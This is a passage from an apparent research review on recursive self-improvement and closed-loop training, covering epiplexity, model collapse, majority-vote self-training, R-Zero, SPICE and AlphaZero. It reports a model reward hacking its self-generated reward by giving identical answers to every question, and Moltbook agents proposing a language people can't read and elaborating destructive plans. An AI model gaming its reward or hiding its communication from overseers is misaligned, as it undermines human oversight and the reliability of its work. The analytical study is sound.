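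Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, defines the mutual information of two objects as

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This is the number of bits one saves by describing the objects together. A novel and its translation, for example, would have a lot of mutual information. For any computable transformation f,

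I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c

The constant c depends on f but not on x or y. It is needed because the program for f might contain facts about y. Adding random choices hardly helps, since the chance of gaining k bits by luck is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant. Levin compares this limit to the fact that torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime.

Levin had announced results of this kind for infinite sequences in 1974 without proving them. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) contains the first published proof of the version that allows random choices.

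Together, these theorems mean that a sealed system can't learn by thought alone about a part of the world that its data have no bearing on. They don't establish how much information the data contain, which was the real question in the dispute about the falling apple.

### What the theorems leave open

Zenil and colleagues use a simple example to show how a learner can gain knowledge from data that never change. A row of n positions contains a single 1, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and zeros everywhere else. A learner that reads the first b positions gains, on average, this many bits of information about where the 1 is:

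log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

Suppose a row of 1,024 positions contains a single 1, which is equally likely to be in any of them. Identifying its position takes 10 bits of information, and a learner that has read none of the row has 0 bits. If the learner reads 512 positions, half the time it finds the 1 and has all 10 bits. The other half of the time it has ruled out 512 positions, which gives it 1 bit, so the average is 5.5 bits. Once it has read the whole row it has 10 bits, although the row has not changed.

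Factoring a number requires no new data, whereas a sceptic could object that a learner receives new data every time it looks at another position. Anyone who has read the number 8,051 has all the data there are about its factors, but most people would need to do some work to find 83 and 97. In Shannon's terms, there is no uncertainty about the factors, because the number determines them. For a number with 600 digits, the work can be far beyond any existing computer.

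Levin's 1984 paper describes a search method that works on any problem whose answers are quick to check. It tries programs in an order that depends on their length and running time, and it is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor. But this factor roughly doubles with every bit of the best method's length. If the best method took 100 bits to write down, the factor would be about 10³⁰. So a sealed system's ability to find something in principle is very weak evidence that a real one would.

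Zenil and colleagues conclude that the theorems can't be used to choose a method of inference, because all methods obey them. This is true, but the group also has its own method to promote, the Coding Theorem Method. It estimates which explanations are simple by running large numbers of small programs and counting how often each output appears. The row example applies equally well to a neural network, so it gives no particular support to their method.

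### A short rulebook

Games show how much knowledge can follow from very little information. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The rules fit in a sentence and include no strategy. But a player who faces four matches always loses, because any move leaves between one and three for the opponent to take. The same reasoning applies to eight, twelve, sixteen and twenty. The first player can therefore always win by taking one match and leaving a multiple of four after every later turn.

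Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. AlphaZero's learning algorithm and the rules of chess are both short, and it uses no human games, but its trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. The network has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program (the rules, the algorithm and a random seed) would reproduce it after enough computation. The researchers think it is a clear mistake to conclude from this that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

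### Epiplexity

Classical information theory gives this odd answer because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, one that could work out perfect play as soon as it saw the rules. Finzi and colleagues instead define information for an observer with limited time, T. They call this quantity epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

Imagine that this observer has to send someone a data set X in as few bits as possible. It can send a program P that predicts the data, followed by whatever details the program didn't predict. Among all programs that run within time T, let P* be the one that minimises the total cost

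|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average cost of the details. The epiplexity S and the "time-bounded entropy" H are the two parts of this minimum:

S = |P*| and H = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Suppose a data set contains a million bits. If they are coin flips, the best program is a tiny one that gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. If the bits strictly alternate between 0 and 1, both the epiplexity and the entropy are tiny. If the best program is 50,000 bits long and the remaining details take 600,000 bits to describe, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. Those 50,000 bits are the structure that a learner could extract and perhaps use elsewhere.

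The answer depends on the observer. A pseudorandom generator, a standard tool in cryptography, might turn 256 random bits into a million that look random. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but to an observer with limited time and no access to the original bits, it is nearly a million bits of noise with almost no structure. The computation has made the output unpredictable to that observer without giving them anything to learn. This example assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

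Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One method plots the network's loss during training and measures the area between this curve and the final loss. If the loss falls far and slowly, the network has absorbed a lot. A second method is more rigorous but takes more compute. It trains a student network on the output of a teacher network and adds up how far apart their predictions are at each step. The first method typically gives figures several times larger, but the two sets of figures correlate well across the data sets the researchers tested.

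*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes predictive V-information, a measure of information for a limited observer that predates the one Finzi and colleagues proposed. Computation can increase this earlier measure too. Finzi and colleagues object that it limits how long an observer can spend using a model but not how long the observer can spend finding one.

### Three paradoxes and some experiments

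Epiplexity is meant to explain three apparent paradoxes in classical theory. The most relevant here is that models learn from synthetic data and self-play, even though computation supposedly adds no information. To study this, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata. Given a row of 64 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, each model had to predict the row after 48 applications of a fixed rule.

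The experiment compared three cellular automaton rules. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, so there was little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise to them. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high. The rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computing to run. More computing therefore doesn't guarantee that a closed system will learn more, because the system could easily spend its time producing data it can't learn from, as with rule 30.

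Another paradox is that the order of data can affect what a model learns, even though in classical theory the total information is the same in any order. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final position, which a model can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. This harder order gave higher epiplexity, except when the models had very little computing power. After some further training, models that had learned from the harder order were just as good at chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

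The remaining paradox is that a model trained only to imitate data can apparently learn more than was in the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name at the end of the book has to work it out from the clues.

One experiment tested this idea with random sequences of eight symbols. The program that generated them only had to look up the probabilities of the next symbol in a table. The model saw the table with some parts missing, so it also had to estimate those parts from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, even though the generating program did no estimation. Epiplexity was highest when some, but not all, of the table was missing.

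In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power seemed to learn shortcuts, such as how moving patterns behave when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The model had probably learned the simple rule and no longer needed the shortcuts. High epiplexity can therefore be a sign of limited computing power as well as of rich data. Finzi and colleagues don't expect this reversal to be common with natural data.

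These experiments are good evidence that computation can give a limited learner something new to learn. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which they acknowledge is only a modest amount of structure. They also stress that a model can absorb a lot of structure irrelevant to the task someone cares about.

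For natural data there also seems to be a ceiling. Using published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and data sets grow, they estimate the epiplexity that a data set of D tokens would have with unlimited computing power:

S = (β/(1 − β)) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

Here β and D₀ are constants that depend on the kind of data. If β were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would contain about five times as much learnable structure. But if D stays the same, extra computing power eventually stops helping. The formula describes current neural networks, and it suggests that today's methods can't replace new data with computing power indefinitely. A better learning algorithm might extract more from the same data.

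### Derivable and contingent questions

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has about its particular environment from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A system in a sealed data centre can keep accumulating structure after it has stopped gaining information about the world. For example, a model could learn everything about rule 54 without learning anything about medicine.

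Whether computation alone can answer a question depends on where the answer would come from. Some questions are derivable: their answers follow from what the system already has. A proof follows from axioms, an algorithm's output follows from its code and input, and a winning strategy follows from the rules of the game. Other questions are contingent, meaning that the system's data leave the answer open, such as whether a new molecule damages the liver or whether shoppers will pay more for a smaller phone. A sealed system can work on derivable questions for as long as it has computing power, but on contingent ones it will reach the limit set by the data-processing inequality.

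Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish between searching more deeply through existing evidence and acquiring new evidence. They point out that scientists alternate between the two, using a theory to choose an experiment and then using the result to develop a new theory.

The line between what can be derived and what must be measured moves as people learn more. Engineers can now mostly derive whether a steel beam will hold a given load, but only because they have measured the strength of steel. Deriving a drug's effect from the laws of physics would require knowing the state of the patient's body in enormous detail, and even then the calculation would probably be impossible in practice. Finzi and colleagues similarly think that simulating natural data from basic physics would take more computing power than any physical observer is likely to have.

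According to *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a risk model can learn a good deal from a simulator of financial crises, because the model receives only the simulated prices and has to discover the patterns behind them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, there may be very little left to learn. The model is therefore learning the consequences of the assumptions built into the simulator. If the simulator's designers overlooked one of the ways banks fail, the model won't discover it by running the simulator more often.

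### Training runs as experiments

AI research falls between these kinds of question. Code, data and random numbers together determine the result of a training run, apart from small variations in the hardware, but the run feels like an observation of nature because nobody can predict its result exactly. Whether one training method predicts a stored collection of text better than another is still a derivable question, and it can be answered inside a sealed data centre.

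The winning method may or may not also produce a better chemist or salesperson. A test that the laboratory stored before it closed itself off is only a sample of the world, and it can become uninformative if the laboratory keeps using it to choose between methods. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the laboratory tries 1,000 equally good training methods, each producing a model that can answer half of such questions. Luck will typically move each score by about 1.6 percentage points. If the models' luck is independent, the best score will probably be about 55 per cent. The laboratory would gain nothing by choosing that method because of its score.

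An open system can discover its mistakes by collecting new questions. A self-contained system can also do this in arithmetic or programming, because it can write new problems and check the answers itself. But it can't obtain new facts about customers or chemicals.

The same distinction applies to the learning algorithm that Forethought expects AI to invent. An AI can work out by computation alone how well the algorithm learns virtual tasks, but it needs evidence from the world to know how closely those tasks resemble real jobs.

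### Self-reference and undecidability

According to another group of arguments, logic limits self-improvement however much data a system has. These arguments build on results such as the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can correctly tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

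Whether a change is an improvement depends on what the program does, so these results could limit a system that tries to verify its own improvements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues don't regard self-reference itself as an obstacle, since a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can use complete descriptions of themselves. They think a capacity of this kind may be *necessary* for sustained self-improvement, but they also claim that no general procedure can decide whether a given change is an improvement.

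In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that any computable procedure for certifying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, will either certify some systems that lack it or miss some that have it. He concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement make no sense if they depend on a system certifying its own general intelligence.

Even if both claims are right, they concern procedures that must give the correct answer in every case. Many individual cases are easy. For example, a program that only prints the number 5 will clearly stop. A self-improving system can discard any change it can't evaluate, though it will then miss some improvements. It can also accept changes that are only probably good. Suppose each change it accepts has a nine in ten chance of raising its ability by one unit and otherwise lowers it by one. After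 100 changes, its ability will have risen by about 80 units, even though about ten of the changes were mistakes. Zhang and colleagues themselves report that working systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark tests.

Majumdar's own measure of general performance is an average over tasks:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A)]

Here Π(τ, A) is how well agent A does on task τ, and the average is over some distribution of tasks. Anyone who can draw tasks from that distribution can estimate the average. If each task has a time limit and the agent either passes or fails, its success rate on 10,000 random tasks will be within about one percentage point of the true average 95 per cent of the time. A system can compare itself with a proposed successor in this way without solving any undecidable problem.

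The limits of logic are also a poor reason to prefer open systems, because connecting a computer to a thermometer doesn't help it solve the halting problem. *Forbidden Information*, by Levin, extends this point to people. Gödel had hoped that mathematicians could keep recognising new axioms by insight and eventually settle every clear yes-or-no question. Levin proves that any complete answer to a broad class of questions would contain a great deal of information about a specific number whose digits no program can compute. Calculation and random guessing can't supply this information. Levin postulates, but doesn't prove, that no other physical process can either. If he is right, no sealed system, open system or human mathematician can answer all of these questions.

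Improving on average still has risks. The 80-unit figure holds only if the system keeps recognising good changes nine times out of ten, and a mistake that damages its judgement could lower that rate for every later change. The average also has to be over the right tasks. Majumdar argues that even a very small change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as generally intelligent. A sealed system can draw its 10,000 tasks only from those it has stored or can invent. If the world's tasks are different, a larger sample will only estimate the wrong average more precisely.

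## What happens when models learn from their own output without an independent check

A sealed data centre that has run out of stored tasks can still use its model to write new text and train the next model on that text. Whether the next model is better depends on what the training rewards. The simplest case to analyse is training that rewards only imitation.

### Why a perfect copy is no improvement

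Suppose a model gives each possible text X a probability Q(X), and its successor gives the same text a probability R(X). If the successor trains on the first model's output, its average loss is

E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the first model's output, which the successor can't change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the first model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree exactly, so the best possible successor is a copy. This calculation is the basis for Zenil and colleagues' claim, mentioned earlier, that a closed distributional loop doesn't improve by itself.

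For example, suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a successor is trained on its answers. An exact copy would have an average loss of about 0.88 bits per answer. A successor that was right 90 per cent of the time would have a higher loss, about 1.10 bits, because it would give too little probability to the original's wrong answers. Training would push this better model back towards 70 per cent.

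To get anything else, someone or something has to change the target. Zenil and colleagues represent this with a weight w(x), which determines how much each example counts in training. The ideal successor then reproduces the reweighted distribution

Q_w(x) = w(x) × Q(x) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a checker keeps every right answer and throws out nine in ten of the wrong ones, about 96 per cent of the remaining answers are right, and so are 96 per cent of the ideal successor's. All of that improvement comes from the checker. A checker that can't tell right from wrong keeps the same share of both and leaves the model at 70 per cent.

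### Losing variety by chance

A real successor sees only a finite sample, so it doesn't copy its predecessor exactly. Zenil and colleagues isolate the effect with a very simple model, in which each generation draws N samples from the current distribution and the frequencies in that sample become the next distribution. They measure diversity by

V(q) = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

This is the chance that two random draws differ, which is 3/4 for four equally likely answers and 0 when only one answer is left. On average, each generation keeps

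E[V(qₜ₊₁)] = (1 − 1/N) × V(qₜ)

so it loses 1/N of the remaining diversity. If N is 100, half is gone after about 69 generations and nine-tenths after about 230. Larger samples slow the loss, and with N at 10,000 the first half takes nearly 7,000 generations.

Rare outputs are the most likely to be lost. An output the model produces 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 100 samples, and once it is absent no later generation can bring it back. If N stays fixed, eventually only one output remains, and chance determines which. Zenil and colleagues present this as a narrow result about resampling. A neural network generalises from its sample, so it may keep rare outputs that resampling would lose, or distort ones that resampling would keep.

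### How much outside data is enough

Now suppose each generation learns from a mixture. A share αₜ comes from a fixed outside distribution P and the rest from the current model:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. If the share αₜ stayed at 1 per cent, the error would halve in 69 generations and keep shrinking towards zero.

It is natural to infer that the outside share has to stay above some fixed level forever. The current version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues rejects this claim as too strong. If the share at step t is 1/(t + 2), it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on towards zero, and the fraction of the initial error that remains is

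1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(t + 1)

after t steps. One per cent is left after 99 steps, and in the end nothing. But if the share is 1/(t + 2)², the remaining fraction is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

which never falls below 1/2, so half the error is permanent. The difference is that the first series of shares adds up to infinity and the second doesn't.

This result ignores sampling noise. In this model, the system can overcome that too if the sample size N multiplied by the outside share also grows without limit. Zenil and colleagues give the example of N = (t + 2)² with a share of 1/(t + 2). When the sample reaches 10,000, the outside share is 1 per cent, or 100 examples. When it reaches a million, the share is 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 examples. The outside share shrinks toward zero, but the system uses more outside data in every generation, so it is still an open system.

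The mixture model also assumes that P never changes. If the outside source is an economy that reacts to the AI, as in Bradley's objection, a shrinking share of outside data might no longer be enough.

### Model collapse

Researchers have found similar losses in real generative models. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) made the problem widely known. When each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output in place of the earlier data, the models can lose rare events and amplify distortions.

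Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that keeping the old data and adding the synthetic data to it can prevent the degradation. The resampling model helps to explain why. If each generation adds its 100 samples to a pool and the next generation draws from the whole pool, the first addition removes on average 1/400 of the diversity, the second 1/900 and the third 1/1,600. The losses total less than 0.7 per cent, however many generations follow.

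A self-contained system can also keep its starting data, because those data are already inside it. Model collapse is therefore a weaker argument against self-contained improvement than people often think. It is an argument against discarding the starting data. But keeping those data only preserves what the models already had and does not improve them.

Researchers disagree to some extent about how little synthetic data does harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can trigger collapse, meaning that enlarging the training set stops helping. Zenil and colleagues respond to this kind of claim by arguing that the outcome depends on how the models use the data as well as on the synthetic share. These views can both be right, since a model can stop benefiting from more data without getting worse.

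Later work has concentrated on choosing which synthetic examples to keep. A 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues concludes that scaling up with synthesized data requires verification. A 2026 survey of the field by Chen and colleagues finds that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement where the checks are better. In one study in the survey, nine language models revised their own drafts of literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology more, and more consistently, than faithfulness to the original. They also moved the text closer to how the revising model would have written it anyway.

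### A model that marks its own answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to copy its own output, so it is unclear how far the findings on collapse apply to it. But it needs a reward, and without an independent check the reward has to come from the model itself. The usual method is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct.

Training a model on the answer it gives most often can work because that answer may be right even when most of its attempts are wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right 40 per cent of the time and spreads the other 60 per cent over many different wrong answers. The right answer wins nearly every vote among its attempts, and training on the winning answers could bring the model close to 100 per cent on that question. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, that answer usually wins,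 and training makes it more common.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and every answer that matched the majority answer for its problem earned a reward of 1. People had written the problems, but the model never saw their solutions. The researchers then measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

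At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before with each of three training sets. With two of them, it matched the peak of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third set, 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75 per cent of the other model's final performance. Then its accuracy collapsed, while the other model kept improving slowly. Long training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

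The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell. The model had learned to write almost random text and then give the same final answer to nearly every question. If all 32 answers to every question are "1", they agree perfectly and earn the maximum reward. This is the best possible behaviour under the reward the researchers had set, so the training had not malfunctioned.

Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies. One was to stop training early, using the model's accuracy on about 170 problems with known answers (1 per cent of the DAPO set) to decide when. This worked well, but it relies on a small independent check.

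Another remedy is to collect all the votes from the original model before training and never update them. Training was then much more stable and the results were about as good. But the judge no longer improves along with the learner, which recursive self-improvement requires it to do. The similar results suggest that most of the benefit came from making the model consistently give answers it could already find.

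The remedy that most helps the self-contained side is to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The model can select these without an answer key by choosing the questions on which its votes agree most. Trained this way, it completed three passes without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained on all the problems with correct answers. But Shafayat and colleagues describe this as delaying the reward hacking. It also works by avoiding hard problems, which a system meant to surpass its makers must eventually attempt.

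No collapse occurred when the model trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. Once it settled on an answer to each problem, every attempt earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from.

### When the model also writes the questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) removed the human-written problems as well. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers to a question disagree, and the highest when only half of them match the most common answer. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of these questions, using its own majority vote as the answer key.

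Three rounds of *R-Zero* raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.49 points. The training focused on mathematics, but some of the ability transferred. Huang and colleagues report that the larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests.

The answer key got worse over the same three rounds. According to VentureBeat, the share of majority votes that were correct, as judged by a much stronger model, fell from 79 per cent to 63 per cent. The questions were getting harder, so the drop doesn't mean that the Solver was getting worse. But the problem is difficult to escape because the Challenger is designed to look for questions that split the Solver's vote, which is where the vote is least trustworthy. Chengsong Huang, who led the work, acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for self-evolving systems.

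A later Meta paper describing another system reports that R-Zero's performance starts to decline after three or four rounds. If the labels are the cause, more computing power wouldn't help, because it would only produce more questions with unreliable answers.

### Self-play with and without a library

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes such plateaus to two causes. Errors in questions and answers accumulate as a model trains on them, and the questioner and solver have the same knowledge, so neither can give the other much that is new. As a remedy, the Challenger reads a document and writes a question whose answer it takes from the text, while the Reasoner answers without seeing the document.

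The Challenger's reward depends on how often the Reasoner succeeds. For each question the Reasoner gives eight answers, each of which scores 1 if it matches the document and 0 if it doesn't. If Var is the variance of those scores, the reward is

exp( −(Var − 0.25)² / 0.02 )

Four right answers out of eight give a variance of 0.25 and a reward of 1, while eight out of eight give a reward of only about 0.04. The Challenger therefore has to write harder questions as the Reasoner improves. It first wrote a question about the diameter of the Moon, based on a passage about the solar system. Later it wrote one about an alien moon that exactly covers its star in an eclipse, where the Reasoner had to work out how far away the star was.

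Both roles improved. Later Challengers cut an early Reasoner's success rate from 55 to 35 per cent, and later Reasoners raised the success rate on an early Challenger's questions from 55 to 85 per cent.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero (no documents) | Larger model writes the questions | SPICE |
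|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE and R-Zero differ in more than their access to documents, so a fairer test of the documents' effect is to run SPICE without them. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 35.8 and reached 40.7 without documents, compared with 43.9 with them. Training without documents therefore produced about 60 per cent of the improvement (4.9 of 8.1 points).

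Liu and colleagues write that models without outside grounding "inevitably plateau or collapse", but in this run the model made a smaller gain and did not collapse. The run lasted 640 steps on one small model, which is too little to establish that a plateau or collapse is inevitable.

The type of document also mattered. The model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents. It improved most in the subjects its documents covered, as one would expect if documents help by covering a subject as well as by providing harder puzzles.

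It is less clear which side of the larger dispute SPICE supports. Liu and colleagues describe the documents as an external environment, but they collected all 20,000 before training began. In Schaul's terms, a system with a fixed set of documents is a self-contained system with good starting data. The experiment is evidence that a learner needs something to work from besides its own output, but it didn't test whether new documents have to keep arriving.

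### Attempts to go further

Two systems of this kind from 2026, *Dr. Zero* and *MM-Zero*, add tools. *Dr. Zero* trains agents that can search for information, and attributes earlier systems' weakness on open-ended factual questions partly to a lack of varied data and tools. Its agents match or exceed strong ones that learned from human examples, but the search engine gives them a large source of outside information. *MM-Zero* reports gains in visual reasoning without any starting images. One copy of the model invents a scene and a question, another writes a program that draws the scene, and a third answers the question. Running the program determines what is in the picture, but doesn't check whether the question is good or the answer is right.

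*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, which usually has no answer key, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge to the Challenger and Solver. A judge that learns could help if it is better at recognising good answers than the Solver is at producing them. It could also become less reliable as the questions get harder, as a majority vote does.

To overturn the earlier results, a self-judging system would have to keep improving on tests it can't influence, long past the point where R-Zero and the majority-vote experiment stalled. Its judgements would also have to stay accurate as its questions got harder. An early gain over the starting model wouldn't be enough, because both had one.

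### Can an isolated system stay safe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to safety in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They claim that no society of AI agents can continuously self-evolve, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time.

The argument starts from an ideal distribution π*, which gives every text the probability it would have if a model fully respected human values. Nobody can write π* down, and it serves only as a standard of comparison. The system is isolated when the agents' next state depends only on their present state, with no further input from π*. The data-processing inequality then implies that the agents can't learn anything more about human values.

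This alone doesn't show that the agents become less safe, because the information could stay the same. Safety declines because of sampling. In each round the agents write N texts, filter them by their own criteria and train to imitate the rest. A kind of behaviour with probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of appearing in none of the N texts. If one reply in 10,000 is a careful answer to an unusual medical emergency, and N is 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that the round contains no such reply. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the training data, training makes it less likely on average. Over many rounds the careful replies would become rarer, and the agents would either do something unsafe instead or keep only a few safe behaviours.

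The argument depends heavily on that assumption, which is plausible, but a model that has learned to be careful in general might stay careful in situations it no longer practises. The theorem also applies only once some safe behaviour has become this rare. The mathematics supports the formal conclusion that isolated self-evolution "typically" makes safety worse, but not the abstract's stronger claim that the combination is impossible.

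Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics. This argument is even less convincing because, like von Foerster's proof, it fails for a data centre that can give off heat. They describe the loss of safety as rising entropy, but one of their examples is an agent that repeatedly posts the same sentence, and such output has almost no Shannon entropy.

Much of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent there invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote scriptures. Some agents added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, while others proposed a compact symbolic language that people would find hard to read. Wang and colleagues selected these cases, so the examples don't show how common such behaviour is or whether it is increasing. Some of it may be role-play. In one case classified as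 collusion, an agent posted a secret access key and others joined in the joke, but they also warned people not to use the key and advised replacing it. The cases also show agents influencing one another within conversations, whereas the theorem is about models that retrain on their own output.

Wang and colleagues ran two self-evolving systems for 20 rounds, both using Qwen3-8B. One used reinforcement learning, following the design of *Dr. Zero*, and the other stored summaries of its conversations in a memory. After each round, they attacked the models with 50 harmful requests and asked them 817 questions that test truthfulness. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The memory system's vulnerability to attack grew more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

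Both systems became less safe, but it is hard to say that isolation was the reason because the experiment had no comparison group that trained for as long with outside correction. Other researchers had already found that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety, so further training of any kind might have had a similar effect. It is also unclear whether *Dr. Zero* was isolated, because it was built for agents that search for information and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the search tool.

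Wang and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that nobody should assume a closed system will stay safe just because it started safe. Their results support this claim much better. The majority-vote experiment also supports it, since a system that lost the ability to do mathematics while training on mathematics could presumably lose other qualities that its reward doesn't measure.

Their proposed remedies include human reviewers and fresh data from the world, but also fixed safety rules, regular comparison with the original model, and returning to an earlier version when the agents drift too far. Developers could build in the last three before closing the system, which would leave it self-contained in Schaul's sense. However, the fixed rules wouldn't cover any danger the developers hadn't foreseen.

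## What self-practice achieves with an independent check

In the majority-vote experiments, the judge became less reliable as the questions got harder. Board games don't have this problem, because their rules determine the winner just as reliably for champions as for beginners. The best evidence for self-contained learning comes from such games, and from mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the result.

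### How AlphaGo Zero turned rules into skill

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used no human games. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules, including how to score a finished game, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a position. They also designed its network and search method. The network's weights started out random.

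For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates a value v, between −1 and 1, that predicts who will win. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations that followed promising lines of play. At every step of a simulation it chose the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the simulations have reached through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network assigns to that move. N(a) is the number of times the simulations have tried the move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the program tries the move, so the program also tries moves it has explored less.

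When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then lowers

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

where π(a) is the share of the simulations that tried move a. The first part brings the predicted value closer to the real result. The second brings the network's first impression closer to what the search concluded. If the network gave a good move a probability of 5 per cent, but the search spent 60 per cent of its simulations on it, training pushes the 5 towards 60. The next search then starts from a better first impression and finds things that the previous one missed.

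The match game described earlier, in which players take up to three matches and whoever takes the last one wins, is simple enough that this process can be followed by hand. Even random players finish their games, and from the results the program soon learns that a player who faces one, two or three matches can win at once. It can then look one move ahead and find that a player who faces four will lose. Once the network has learned this, the same short search shows that five, six and seven are winning positions and eight is a losing one. The program's knowledge spreads backwards in this way from the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner, to the beginning.

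AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2018, applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

| System | Training time | Games against itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | Beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger version, 89–11 |
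| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against the program Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Won 91 per cent of games against the program Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | Won 61 per cent of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times are a bit misleading, because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. Self-play needs little experience from outside, but the system has to generate a very large amount itself. A person playing ten games of chess a day would take about 12,000 years to play the 44 million that AlphaZero played.

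Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human experts' games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. This is clear evidence that a system can learn things about Go that its makers did not know, without new information from outside.

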